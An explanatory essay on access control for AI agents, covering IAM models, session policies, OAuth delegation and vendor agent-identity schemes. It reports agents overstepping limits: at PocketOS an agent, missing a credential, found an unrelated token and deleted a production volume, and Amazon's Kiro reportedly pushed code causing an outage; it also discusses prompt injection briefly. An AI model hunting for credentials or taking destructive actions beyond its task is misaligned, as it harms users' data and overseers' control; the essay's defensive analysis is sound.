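Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's MCP server instead of calling the API with a token from a file. The user signs in through a browser and picks the workspaces and projects that the agent may reach, and the agent receives short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Crane had criticised this server for using the same authorisation model as the API. The choice of projects is an improvement on an account token, but Abdelwahab goes too far in concluding that an agent cannot "go rogue" there. A fixed set of tools limits what an agent can do, but if one of them can delete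 things, the agent can still delete the wrong thing. The server also does not protect against an account token left on the same machine, where the agent can find it.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon

The second case is smaller, and there is less evidence about it. In December 2025, an outage interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. According to The Stack, the Financial Times cited four Amazon employees in reporting that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused the interruption by pushing code to production. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and described two outages in recent months as small but "entirely foreseeable".

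Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said an engineer's role had been misconfigured and that the same thing "could occur with any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". It also said the interruption affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries, and it called the claim of a second event "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action unless the user configures it otherwise.

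These accounts of the December event conflict less than they seem to, because the employees described what the agent did and Amazon described the access that made it possible. If Kiro worked through the engineer's role, as AWS's statement implies, it inherited all of the role's permissions, including the excess ones. Both accounts are hard to check, since the employees are anonymous and Amazon sells Kiro and has a reason to protect its reputation.

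Amazon responded by making peer review mandatory for access to production, among other safeguards. This suggests that an overly broad role was not the whole problem, because a narrower role would have fixed that. Peer review adds a second person's judgement, which is useful when someone has permission to make a change they should not make.

### Whether an agent makes the same access riskier

Amazon is right that access control does not depend on the tool. The engineer's role would have allowed the same change by script or by hand, just as Railway's API would have deleted the volume for anyone with that token. The case against Amazon's reply is that an agent is more likely than its user to make the damaging request. Abdelwahab supports this with claims of varying strength about how agents behave, and prompt injection gives a further reason.

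Abdelwahab first points out that agents work faster than people and take more turns. This adds little to the argument by itself, because scripts are faster still and companies have run them with broad credentials for decades. The PocketOS deletion took one request, which a person could have pasted into a terminal in less than nine seconds. Speed does more harm when a mistake repeats. If Mary's agent misidentifies which disks are unused, it may delete ten of them before she notices. A script with the same error would do so too, but somebody could have read the script before running it, whereas the agent's next command does not exist until the model generates it.

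Amazon's comparison with "any developer tool" does not hold for prompt injection. If a malicious file contains an instruction to delete a disk, a text editor displays it, while an agent might follow it. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its authority. The comparison with manual action is better, since people fall for fraudulent emails. But neither incident shows any sign of prompt injection. In the Alliance's survey, 81% of respondents agreed that manipulated prompts could make an agent reveal credentials, which measures their concern rather than how often this happens.

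The PocketOS case is better evidence for Abdelwahab's next claim, that an agent's actions are less closely tied to what it was asked to do than a person's are. Crane's agent had a task in staging, and nobody had asked it to delete anything. When a credential was missing, it looked for another one. An ordinary tool would have stopped with an error message because, unlike malware, it isn't programmed to search unrelated files for tokens.

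A developer under pressure might also have used the leftover token. But Crane knew he had made it for managing domains, and would have had to ignore that to use it on a volume. The agent had only a string that worked. Amazon's reply therefore fits its own case, where the role belonged to the engineer using the tool, better than it fits PocketOS, where the agent found a credential on its own.

The last claim is that agents have no real sense of consequences. Abdelwahab argues that a person knows what "production" means even when the API treats it like staging, and Railway says that "a human hesitates before a bad command." But Railway's own experience shows that people often do not hesitate enough. When it introduced the grace period in 2025, before this incident, the company explained that customers had moved too fast or selected the wrong environment, and added, "We've seen it all."

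Human hesitation is still useful, and interfaces can encourage it. The dashboard gave people time to reconsider and a way to undo the action, while the API was designed for callers who had already decided. That design was reasonable when a programmer had written the call in advance, but it is much less so for an agent, which has neither the programmer's preparation nor the dashboard's safeguards. Abdelwahab also claims that a person who makes a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and may make things worse. He offers no figures for this, and Crane describes no further damage after the deletion.

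Broad access is probably more dangerous with an agent than with its user, mainly because agents improvise and can take instructions from strangers. How much more dangerous is unknown. Measuring the difference would require giving engineers and agents the same tasks and the same role, then counting the harmful requests, and two incidents cannot replace that comparison. Amazon's reply shows that a person could have caused the same damage, but it does not show how often a person would have.

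The reply also points to a narrower role as a remedy, but Kiro and the engineer used the same role, so narrowing it would have restricted them both. Similarly, if Mary's administrator removes her permission to delete volumes in order to protect them from her agent, she can no longer delete them herself.

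## Why access rules describe identities and not tasks

A rule that allowed deletions during a clean-up and refused them during other work would suit Mary better than losing the permission altogether. To see why IAM has no obvious place for such a rule, it helps to write the access decision as a function:

```
decide(principal, action, resource, context) = allow or deny
```

AWS evaluates Mary's command using four inputs: her user account, the DeleteVolume action, the volume, and whatever else AWS gathers about the request. Her administrator's policies can only test what these inputs contain, and the task is not one of the inputs.

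### From the access matrix to attributes

The function is much older than cloud computing. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described access control as a table called the access matrix. Each row is a domain, meaning anything with its own set of powers, such as one user of a shared computer. Each column is an object, such as a file or a running program. The cells list what each domain may do to each object. Part of Lampson's example looks like this:

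| | File 1 | File 2 | Process 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain 1 | owner, read, write | | |
| Domain 2 | read | write | wake up |
| Domain 3 | read | owner | |

If domain 2 tries to write to file 1, the program that handles files looks up the cell, finds only "read" and refuses. Most cells in a real system are empty, so Lampson suggested storing the matrix in pieces. A system can keep each row with its domain, as a list of capabilities, or each column with its object, as an access control list. Mary's AWS policy is roughly part of a row, and a Google Cloud allow policy is roughly a column.

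The matrix covers principal, action and resource, and Lampson could use it to describe almost all the schemes then in use. It leaves out context, so the contents of a cell don't depend on the time of day or on what the domain is working on.

Lampson's paper also gives a good reason for basing access decisions on identity. In his simplified example, programs communicate only by messages, and the system adds the sender's number to each message. If program 6389 sends the numbers 31, 45 and 9, the recipient gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9, and the sender cannot alter the first number. The recipient can therefore rely on the sender's identity without trusting the sender. If the sender added a number to indicate its purpose, the recipient would have to trust the sender to state that purpose truthfully.

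Saltzer and Schroeder came closer to defining access by task in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under their principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". If the job is a single task, the permissions should match its task scope, which is the set of operations and resources the task needs. They also described how users can limit their access manually. A user with access to valuable data can sign in as a second principal without that access when doing unrelated work, to prevent accidents. They warned that a borrowed program can use everything its borrower can, just as Mary's agent can use everything she can.

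The principle was a standard for designers to meet, but the access check did not enforce it. Someone still had to work out what a job needed, and the user had to remember to switch principals.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recognised that people can abuse authority they legitimately hold. They discussed the "prescript", a rule that triggers a further step, such as a one-day delay or a second person's agreement, before somebody changes an access list. A stricter version triggers the step before every access. Railway's 48-hour grace period and Amazon's peer review are similar. A prescript brings in independent human judgement, but Saltzer and Schroeder admitted that designers had not developed the idea very far.

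Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, wrote for organisations such as banks and hospitals, where staff come and go and the organisation owns the data. They put a role between the person and the permissions. A role is a set of transactions, and a transaction is a program together with the data it works on. The central rule is:

```
exec(s, t)  ⇒  t ∈ TA(AR(s))
```

Here AR(s) is the role that person s is currently using, and TA gives the transactions that belong to a role. A person can execute a transaction only if it belongs to the role they are currently using.

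Roles made large organisations easier to manage, since an administrator who hires a teller only has to add one person to the teller role. Users also cannot hand their permissions to each other, so a doctor cannot pass the right to prescribe on to a nurse. (This does not restrict a program that the doctor runs, because the program already works under the doctor's role.)

But "job" had come to mean a post, such as teller or pharmacist. Ferraiolo and Kuhn apply least privilege by identifying the user's job in this sense and granting the minimum it requires. They expected a role's transactions to change slowly. A role therefore covers whatever its holder may need over months, which is usually far more than the current task requires.

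Roles are also awkward when access depends on circumstances. Suppose a hospital wants to open medical records only to staff who have had recent privacy training and are in a particular building. With roles alone, it would need a separate role for each combination, a problem known as "role explosion". In *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, written for US federal agencies, Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) describe an alternative in which a policy tests attributes of the caller, attributes of the object and conditions such as time and place. One of their examples lets all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department view the records of heart patients, without naming individual nurses or records. They treat the older models as special cases in which the caller's only attribute is an identity or a role. Mary's policy, which tests the "Owner" tag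 on a disk, is partly attribute-based.

This model added the context, and in principle a task could also be an attribute. Hu and colleagues write that policies are limited only by the language used to write them and "the richness of the available attributes". But an attribute needs a reliable source. A personnel database can supply a nurse's department and a clock can supply the time, but no comparable record exists of what someone is trying to do at a given moment. The guide also notes that people usually assume the caller is human, and employers had little reason to keep such a record for humans.

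The inputs to an access check have changed little over time. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) base their formal model of access for AI agents on a standard check that takes a user, a relation such as "viewer", an object and a context. They argue that traditional frameworks assume "fixed principals, explicit requests, and static scopes", and propose adding the agent's delegation and its limits to the check.

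### Two identical requests

Because the task is not one of the four inputs, no rule over them can match access to tasks. Suppose Mary's company keeps its web domains and its disks in one AWS account. At ten on a Tuesday, Mary gives her agent a task, and there are two versions of what happens next.

In one version, she asks it to retire the old booking service, and the agent correctly deletes the service's volume. In the other, she asks it to point the booking domain at a new server, which means editing a record that tells browsers where to connect. The agent hits an error and tries to fix it by deleting the volume, much as the agent at PocketOS did.

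| Input | Retiring the service | Managing the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Mary | Mary |
| Action | delete volume | delete volume |
| Resource | booking volume | booking volume |
| Context | Tuesday 10:00, Mary's laptop, AWS's command-line tool | Tuesday 10:00, Mary's laptop, AWS's command-line tool |
| Does the deletion belong to the task? | yes | no |

The argument runs as follows:

1. With a given set of policies, IAM's answer depends only on the principal, action, resource and context.
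2. If all four are the same, the answer is the same.
3. All four are the same in the two versions.
4. The deletion belongs to the task in one version and not in the other.
5. IAM therefore gives the wrong answer in one of them, whichever policies the administrator has written.

The agent needs IAM permission to delete the volume when it retires the service, but the same permission lets it destroy the volume during the domain work.

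Real requests arrive at different times, so their contexts are never quite identical. But IAM can't use the time to distinguish tasks unless somebody has specified which task is under way at which time. Marking requests that come from an agent, as AWS can do for agents that use its own MCP servers, doesn't help much either. The mark would distinguish the agent's requests from Mary's, but it would be the same for both of the agent's tasks.

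This argument applies only to policies that stay the same from one task to the next, as Mary's do. IAM can distinguish editing a domain record from deleting a volume because the actions differ. An administrator could make the domain job safe by allowing the edit and refusing the deletion. But the same rule would block the agent from retiring the service, so somebody would have to change the rule when the task changed.

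It also fails if a further input distinguishes the two cases. Ferraiolo and Kuhn described an early form of the problem, using a bank as the example. A teller who enters a deposit and an accounting supervisor who corrects an error need the same read and write access to the same files. No rule about reading and writing can distinguish them, so Ferraiolo and Kuhn made the program part of the permission. The teller may run the deposit program, and the supervisor may run the correction program.

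Their solution works because programmers decide in advance what each program does to the files, and somebody can certify that it does only that. Mary's agent runs the same program for both of her tasks, so the program's name doesn't identify the task. A stated purpose could be the extra input instead, but IAM would need some evidence that the statement is true.

### Why the design was reasonable

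The missing input mattered less when the callers were people and conventional programs. Before Mary deletes a disk herself, she can check the command against her purpose. She also knows her colleagues will ask her about any mistake. AWS similarly says that broad administrator roles rely on the person to recognise production data and judge what to delete. IAM only had to keep Mary away from things her job never required.

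A conventional program has no judgement, but its code limits what it does. A backup program, for example, contains calls to read a database and write a copy, but none to delete a volume. A developer can list the calls in the code and grant permission for only those. Because the program does the same work every night, a rule about its identity is effectively a rule about its task. A bug or an intruder can make the program do something else, which is a good reason to keep its permissions narrow.

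An agent running with Mary's credentials breaks both assumptions. It has permission to do everything Mary's job requires, but Mary does not consider each command before it runs. The agent is also a program, but as AWS points out, its code shows which tools it has but not which ones it will use.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, describe the second problem in terms of credentials. A model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. They list verifying an agent's intent as one of five gaps that no current technology closes. The point about credentials is correct, but it also applies to people, since Mary's password does not guarantee what Mary will do. Employers accept this uncertainty in people partly because people understand their own tasks and have something to lose, and they accept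 conventional programs because somebody can inspect them. Agents vary somewhat as people do, but neither the reasons for accepting people nor the reason for accepting programs applies to them.

Mary's instruction still conveys the purpose to the model, which may follow it correctly most of the time. But when the model does not, AWS can base its decision only on the resulting request.

### Limits that IAM can already carry

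IAM can already limit an agent to a task if somebody expresses the task as operations and resources. AWS has several tools for this.

The closest fit is a session policy. When a program requests temporary credentials for a role, it can attach a policy that applies only to that session. The session's permissions, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, are the intersection of the role's policy and the session policy, which means that both must allow an operation. Suppose that Mary's role allows her to edit domain records and delete volumes, and that she attaches a session policy for the domain job:

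```
Role:            { edit records, delete volumes }
Session policy:  { edit records }
Intersection:    { edit records }
```

With these credentials, the agent can point the domain at the new server, but AWS will refuse to delete the volume. The session policy can only remove permissions, so even if it also allowed the agent to start servers, AWS would still refuse to start them, because the role does not allow it. When Mary wants to retire the booking service, she can use the same role with a session policy that allows only the deletion of that volume. The two tasks run under different policies, so the argument from identical requests no longer applies.

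The intersection has an exception for some resources, such as storage folders, that can have policies of their own. AWS explains that an allow in such a policy can sometimes permit an operation that the session policy doesn't allow. An explicit deny still prevails, so an administrator who wants to rule out an operation should deny it rather than just leave it off the list.

A permission boundary also works by intersection, but an administrator attaches it to a user or role in advance and it stays there. It limits the permissions that other policies can grant. If the administrator creates a role for Mary's agent with a boundary that excludes volume deletion, the agent cannot delete a volume during the domain job, even if the role's own policy allows it. The boundary also prevents the agent from retiring the booking service. A boundary is therefore good for blocking operations that an agent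 should never perform, but less useful for those it should perform only on some days.

Tags allow access rules to take account of part of the task. One of AWS's example policies lets someone delete a user account only if its "status" tag is set to "terminated". Mary's administrator could let her agent delete only disks tagged "unused". This would have stopped the agent from deleting her disk by mistake, as long as Mary had tagged the disks correctly and the agent could not change the tags. But finding out which disks were unused was most of the work she wanted the agent to do.

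AWS also lets software suppliers request temporary access to a customer's account through a policy template that defines the permissions they need. A condition can limit how long the access lasts, such as two hours in AWS's example. Such a template comes fairly close to granting permission for a standard task, such as installing the supplier's product.

Who can use these tools depends on how the agent works. A company that writes its own agent can have the surrounding program request new credentials with a suitable session policy for every tool call. The user of a ready-made coding assistant, such as Kiro or Anthropic's Claude Code, usually chooses a role in a configuration file before the agent starts, and AWS notes that this user cannot attach session policies to individual calls. Mary could still create a session with narrow permissions herself and start the assistant with those credentials.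 She would also have to keep her ordinary access key somewhere the agent cannot read it, because a session policy does not restrict other credentials on the machine.

### Who writes the limits

The administrator is right that IAM can enforce a limit for a single task, but somebody has to write that limit. One policy for a nightly backup lasts for years. If Mary gives her agent a dozen different jobs a day, though, each in a sentence or two, somebody has to turn each job into a list of operations and resources before the agent can start.

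Preparing a role for every possible job is hopeless. Suppose Mary has 20 disks and a clean-up could involve any combination of them. A policy can either include or leave out permission to delete each disk, independently of the others, so the number of different sets of permissions is:

```
2 × 2 × ... × 2  (20 times)  =  2^20  =  1,048,576
```

This count includes the set with no disks and the set with all of them. A 21st disk would double it. The count is the same for any 20 independent permissions, and a cloud platform has far more than 20.

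The figure is a strong argument against preparing roles in advance but a weak one against session policies. Mary needs only one policy for each job she gives the agent, not a million, and she can write it when she assigns the job. Her work therefore grows with the number of jobs, not the number of possible sets.

Even so, writing the policy might take longer than doing the job by hand. Mary would also have to translate a simple wish into a specialised language, and Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 that users make errors when they have to do this.

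She may not know what to write, either, because the agent chooses its steps as it goes. Retiring the booking service might require a final copy of the data, or a change to a domain record that nobody remembered. Ibrahim and Li consider it infeasible to list every operation an agent may need. They recommend reusing an organisation's existing access rules to limit the resources the agent can reach. This seems right for open-ended work, but too pessimistic for a task like a domain change, which needs only a few operations. If the list omits one the agent needs, the agent will stop halfway, and Mary may be tempted to restart it with her full access.

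AWS proposes that administrators avoid much of this work by asking how much damage would be acceptable if the agent used every permission it had, rather than what the agent needs. They can answer this once for each agent or environment, without knowing its future tasks. The resulting limits will be looser than a task requires, but administrators will have time to write them, unlike a separate policy for each task.

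If software writes the policies, the objection about labour mostly disappears. A program could probably turn "point the booking domain at the new server" into a short session policy in seconds, and the number of possible policies would not matter. The software would still have to work out the scope of the task from the same loose sentence that the agent receives. If Mary asks for the removal of "the unused test disks", the software must determine which disks she means. It could pick the wrong one, just as the agent did, and AWS would then allow the deletion. To avoid that, it could include all of Mary's disks, but the agent would then be free to make its original mistake.

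This would still help somewhat. If the software writes the policy before the agent reads any outside material, an instruction hidden in a web page cannot widen it later, provided that the agent has no other credentials. Mary could also review a list of three disks before approving it, which is easier than watching every command.

How much the software helps therefore depends on the kind of mistake. In the domain job, the software only has to determine that changing a domain record does not involve deleting a volume, which is much easier than identifying the right disks. A policy based on that would stop a deletion like the one at PocketOS, but it would not stop the agent from entering the wrong server address in the right record.

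## What the identity of an agent could be

Mary and her agent share one principal, so a policy that restricts the agent restricts her too. If IAM recognised the agent as a separate principal, her administrator could write rules for the agent alone. But someone would first have to decide what the new identity refers to, because "the agent" can mean a language model, a product or one process that runs for ten minutes.

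### Six candidates

Two cases help to compare the possibilities. In the first, Mary's company runs two copies of its own disk agent, one retiring the old booking service and the other pointing a domain at a new server. In the second, a single copy runs in the team's chat channel and takes requests from Mary and Bob, who have different permissions.

| What the identity refers to | Example | Two copies, different tasks | One copy, two users |
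|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | same identity | same identity |
| Product | Cursor | same | same |
| Deployment | the company's disk agent, with its instructions and tools | same | same |
| Running instance | one process on one server | different | same |
| Session | one conversation | different | different only if Mary and Bob have separate conversations |
| Task | retiring the booking service | different | different if each task comes from one person |

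A model's identity is too broad for access control. Every company that uses Claude Opus 4.6 would share it, and Otsuka and colleagues point out that two deployments of the same model share it even if they behave differently. The cloud also has no good way to check which model an agent is running. Developers publish model cards, which describe a model's training and intended use, but a card gives no cryptographic guarantee that a particular program is running that model. A product is easier to recognise, since an OAuth application usually registers with the service it connects to. An administrator could use the product's identity to block a faulty coding tool everywhere, but not to treat one copy differently from another.

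A deployment may last for months, so an administrator can write a policy for it in advance and an investigator can look up everything it has done. However, a policy for the deployment gives both copies permission to delete the volume, although only the one retiring the booking service needs it.

Giving each running instance its own identity distinguishes the two copies. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for identifying running software, can work at this level. An identity service checks properties of a process before issuing it a short-lived certificate. According to Otsuka and colleagues, thousands of instances of the same agent may run at once, and the certificate authenticates "the container and not the content". A process also keeps its identity when it finishes one task and starts another, so that identity doesn't distinguish the two tasks.

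Only a per-task identity always separates the booking work from the domain work. Unmitigated Risk's *From Persistent to Ephemeral* argues for this approach. Each task gets a new identity that expires when the task ends, so the agent cannot accumulate permissions from one task to the next. But an administrator cannot write a policy for an identity that does not exist yet, so whatever creates the identity has to give it permissions at the same moment. IAM cannot determine from a label such as "task 481" which operations belong to the task.

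In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or depend on the task. A system can use both kinds. AWS already records both a role, which can last for years, and the name of a session that used it. An agent could likewise have a permanent name for its deployment and a temporary label for each task.

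In the second case, the service needs to know both the agent and the person it is working for, but none of the six candidates is the user. If the shared agent has only its own permissions, they must cover what both Mary and Bob ask for, so Bob could ask it to delete a disk that only Mary may delete. Identifying both the agent and the person still fails if Mary writes "clean up the test disks" in the channel and Bob replies "and the old backups", because the agent now has one task from two people. South reports that no popular protocol supports agents shared in this way.

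### Impersonation and delegation

In impersonation, an agent acts with another principal's credential, and the service can identify only that principal. Mary's agent impersonates her when it signs requests with her access key. In delegation, the agent acts for Mary under its own identity, so the service can identify both of them.

The clearest technical statement of the difference comes from Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the IETF standard also known as RFC 8693. It describes how a program can trade one token for another:

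1. The agent's program sends the login server a token that represents Mary, called the subject token. For delegation, it also sends a token that represents the agent, called the actor token.
2. The server checks the tokens. Mary's token may contain a field that names who is allowed to act for her, which the server can compare with the actor token.
3. The server issues a new token for a particular service, usually with a limited scope and lifetime.
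4. The agent's program attaches the new token to its request.

Delegation is impossible unless the program sends an actor token. Even then, the server's policy determines whether the new token includes the actor.

AWS's disk service checks signatures instead, so suppose that Mary's disks are at another provider that accepts these tokens. At ten o'clock on Tuesday 6 October 2026, her agent asks to delete the booking volume. With impersonation, the token contains the following fields, known as claims:

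```
{
  "iss":   "company-login",
  "aud":   "disk-service",
  "exp":   1791284400,
  "sub":   "mary",
  "scope": "delete-volumes"
}
```

The claims give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, the expiry time, the subject and the scope. Computers commonly count time in seconds from the start of 1970, and this token expires at eleven o'clock (UTC). For delegation, the login server adds one claim:

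```
{
  "iss":   "company-login",
  "aud":   "disk-service",
  "exp":   1791284400,
  "sub":   "mary",
  "scope": "delete-volumes",
  "act":   { "sub": "disk-agent" }
}
```

Mary is still the subject, and the "act" claim identifies the agent as the actor. A service that records both claims would write these log entries:

| Field in the log | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:00 | 10:00 |
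| Subject | mary | mary |
| Actor | (none) | disk-agent |
| Operation | delete volume | delete volume |
| Resource | booking volume | booking volume |

In the impersonation entry, nothing distinguishes the agent's deletion from one that Mary made herself. Jones and colleagues note that parts of the identity system may still have information about the impersonation. For example, the login server could have its own record of the exchange, which an investigator could match with the service's log by time. The token can also include a "client_id" claim, which identifies the application that requested it. That would show that the deletion came through a particular product, but not that the product was acting on its own.

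A service must use the "act" claim to write the delegation entry. If it ignores the claim, it will write the same entry and make the same access decision in both cases. Under the standard, a service is to consider the subject's claims and the current actor when it applies its policies, but the standard does not prescribe how to combine their permissions. A service could require that both Mary and the agent have permission to delete the volume, or check only Mary's permission.

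Under the standard, how much access a token grants doesn't depend on whether it is for impersonation or delegation, though people often assume that impersonation means full access and delegation means limited access. Both tokens above have the same scope and lifetime. An impersonation token can have a narrow scope or work only once, and a delegation token can cover everything Mary may do.

Delegation works well for the agent with two users, as long as each request comes from one of them, because the subject changes from Mary to Bob while the actor stays the same. Delegation does not distinguish the two copies of the disk agent unless the login server gives each copy or task its own name, since both tokens would otherwise contain the name "disk-agent".

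### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Entra ID is Microsoft's system for sign-in and access management, and Entra Agent ID extends it to AI agents. An agent's identity consists mainly of a blueprint, which is a template for one kind of agent, and an agent identity, which is the account that one agent of that kind uses. In an example from Microsoft, a company has a blueprint called "Sales Assistant Agent" and separate agent identities for North America, South America and several other sales teams. An agent identity therefore corresponds roughly to one deployment of an agent.

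The blueprint holds the credentials, and the agent identity has no password, key or certificate of its own. To get access for an agent, the software running it authenticates as the blueprint, receives a token for one agent identity, and exchanges that for an access token to the target service. If the agent works by itself, the agent identity is the subject of the access token. If it works for a signed-in user, the user is the subject and the agent identity is the actor, as in the delegation token above.

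This arrangement lets administrators control a whole kind of agent at once. According to Microsoft, they can attach an access policy to a blueprint, and the policy then applies to every agent identity created from it. They can also grant a permission once and let all those identities inherit it. If they disable the blueprint, none of its agents can authenticate. The arrangement also creates a risk, because someone who steals the blueprint's credentials may be able to act as any of its agents.

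Each agent identity can also have a sponsor, a person or group accountable for the agent. Compass Security, which tested the system in 2026, found that sponsors could add other sponsors but had no other technical control over an agent's identity or blueprint. An investigator can contact the sponsor about an agent, but the sponsor may have to find someone else to change the agent's identity or blueprint.

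According to Microsoft, audit logs do not distinguish agent identities from other identity types by default. They record an agent identity's operations under "service principal", Entra's term for the identity of an application. Each entry includes the agent's ID, so an administrator can look up its identity type, but cannot simply filter the log for agents. Some agents also have a second account, because certain systems accept only user accounts. The log shows that account's operations as a user's, which brings back some of the confusion that a separate identity was supposed to remove.

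Microsoft blocks some powerful permissions for agents, including the role of Global Administrator. Compass Security tried to assign agents 1,041 permissions for 79 different resources. Entra refused 97 and allowed 944, or about 91%. The allowed permissions included six that Compass Security considers dangerous, and some had effects similar to those of blocked permissions. It also found no restriction on roles in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. An administrator could make an agent identity an Owner, which gives it full control over the resources concerned.

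These results show which permissions an administrator can grant to an agent, but not which ones agents usually have. An organisation might have good reasons to give an agent a powerful permission, and the product would be less useful if it blocked many of them.

### Google Cloud's Agent Identity

Google Cloud has a similar feature, which its *What's new in IAM* presents as a type of principal distinct from people and service accounts. When a company deploys an agent, Google Cloud gives the agent an identity based on SPIFFE and a certificate that is valid for 24 hours and renews automatically. The identity comes from the cloud resource that hosts the agent, so it too refers to a deployment, although SPIFFE can also identify single processes.

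Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* lists restrictions on agent identities that do not apply to service accounts. Developers cannot create long-lived keys for an agent identity, and other principals cannot impersonate it. Google Cloud also binds the agent's access tokens to its certificate by default.

Administrators can write ordinary IAM policies for one agent, for all the agents in a project or for a whole organisation. They can also limit which resources an agent can reach, whatever its other permissions. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* suggests giving all agents common permissions, such as the use of models, and granting data access separately to each agent that needs it. If the customer turns on logging, entries show both the agent and the user when the agent works on a user's behalf, and only the agent when it works on its own authority.

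The main limitation is that the feature works only on some Google Cloud services. Google Cloud lists three: two platforms for agents and Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs. An agent in a terminal on Mary's laptop does not get an agent identity, even if it works on her Google Cloud resources all day.

Tying the identity to the resource also creates some administrative work. If the company deletes its disk agent and deploys it again with the same name and code, the new agent is a new principal and has none of the permissions that administrators granted to the old one. The old policy entries have no effect, but they remain until somebody removes them. This is inconvenient, but safer than letting any new agent called "disk-agent" take over the old one's access.

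### AWS's context keys

AWS has taken a different approach for agents that use the managed MCP servers it runs for customers. It launched four in preview in 2025, and the most general one can call more than 15,000 AWS operations. AWS says customers did not want to set up a separate permission system for AI, so an agent uses its user's existing credentials. The MCP server adds two pieces of information to the request context, one showing that the request came through a managed MCP server and the other identifying the server.

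Mary's administrator could use the first of these in a rule, written here in the same shortened form as her earlier policy:

```
Effect:     Deny
Action:     ec2:DeleteVolume
Resource:   *
Condition:  aws:ViaAWSMCPService equals "true"
```

Under the rule, Mary can still delete her disks from the command line, but an agent that goes through the MCP server cannot, even though she and the agent remain the same principal.

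Here AWS identifies the route a request took, not the agent that made it. Two agents that use the same server with Mary's credentials get the same marks. A conventional program that called the server would get them too, although AWS describes the keys as a way to tell AI-driven actions from human ones.

The marks also cover only requests sent through the MCP server. If Mary's agent runs `aws ec2 delete-volume` in her terminal, the request goes straight to the disk service without a mark, and the rule above does not apply. The agent may well be able to do this, since requests to the MCP server must be signed with AWS credentials, which are often on Mary's machine. To make the rule reliable, she would have to keep the agent from reaching the credentials or using a terminal.

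### Where the standards stand

Microsoft, Google and AWS thus identify different things. South warned of a similar situation in 2025, in which each vendor develops its own identity system for agents, developers have to connect to each one separately, and each system has its own weaknesses. The OpenID Foundation paper recommends replacing impersonation with delegation, so that an agent can prove what its user has authorised while remaining distinguishable from the user. According to the paper, today's OAuth is adequate when one organisation controls both the agent and its tools and the user is present, but it is less certain to be adequate for agents that cross between organisations or continue working after the user has left.

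NIST's work is at an early stage. In a February 2026 paper, Booth and colleagues proposed a project that would test existing standards with commercial products and produce a practice guide for organisations. The paper consists mostly of questions, including how to identify an agent, how to connect it to a human identity, and how an agent might "convey the intent of its actions". The project would cover agents inside organisations but not unknown agents from elsewhere.

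The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's abstract for a talk scheduled for November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST's centre for the project, the NCCoE, has since published a summary of the comments, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments. (The page now uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where the concept paper had "AI".) NIST separately requested information about the security of AI agents in general, and the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) came from its threat modelling group.

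Token exchange is already on the IETF standards track, but *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that existing standards have no consistent way to represent an actor across different kinds of token, or to indicate what type of entity the actor is. In the delegation token above, only the name "disk-agent" suggests that the actor is an AI agent. A common label for the actor's type would make it easier to filter logs for agents.

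*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan et al., 2026) deals with requests that pass through several agents. A token can list earlier actors in its "act" claim, but the standard treats them as information only and has no common rules for preserving or checking the list. The draft proposes six ways to do so. Both documents are individual drafts, which anyone can submit, and each expires before the end of 2026 unless renewed.

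Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE and a related IETF effort as ready for establishing identity but not for authorisation. They rate OAuth as a partial solution that works for one step of delegation. A company can therefore give its own agents identities now, but it cannot count on another company's services recognising them.

### The case for separate identities

NIST argues that organisations need to treat agents as "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates them. Written out in steps, the argument is:

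1. If an agent uses its user's identity, the log cannot reliably show which of them made a request. With a separate identity, it can.
2. If they share a credential, an administrator cannot cut off the agent without cutting off the user. With a separate identity, the administrator can.
3. If they share a principal, the same policies apply to both. With a separate identity, the agent can have tighter limits.
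4. These benefits are worth the work of managing another identity.
5. Every agent should therefore have its own identity.

The first step is right about Mary's agent. It would also have helped after the Kiro outage at Amazon, because separate log entries for Kiro and the engineer would at least have recorded which of them made the change. At PocketOS, Crane knew within minutes that the agent had deleted his database, so better attribution would have added little. A log also records only which agent acted, not whether a wrong deletion came from a bad instruction, a misreading or a prompt injection.

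Mary could get part of this benefit without a new identity by creating a second access key for her agent. AWS logs which key signed a request, so an investigator who knew which key the agent used could separate its deletions from hers. But only Mary's notes or memory would connect the key to the agent.

A second key also weakens the next step of the argument, since an administrator could deactivate it and leave Mary's own key working. A separate principal would still let the administrator disable all of an agent's credentials together, including any the administrator has forgotten. Even then, a token already in use may keep working. Jones and colleagues explain that a token exchange is a one-time event, so revoking the token that Mary's agent traded in does not necessarily revoke the one it received.

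The case for separate limits is stronger. AWS attaches Mary's permissions to her user account, not to her keys, so the second key can do everything the first can. Session policies can restrict an agent that runs under its user's identity, but somebody has to attach one each time a session starts. A policy on the agent's own principal applies to every session, and Mary's administrator can impose it without relying on her to remember.

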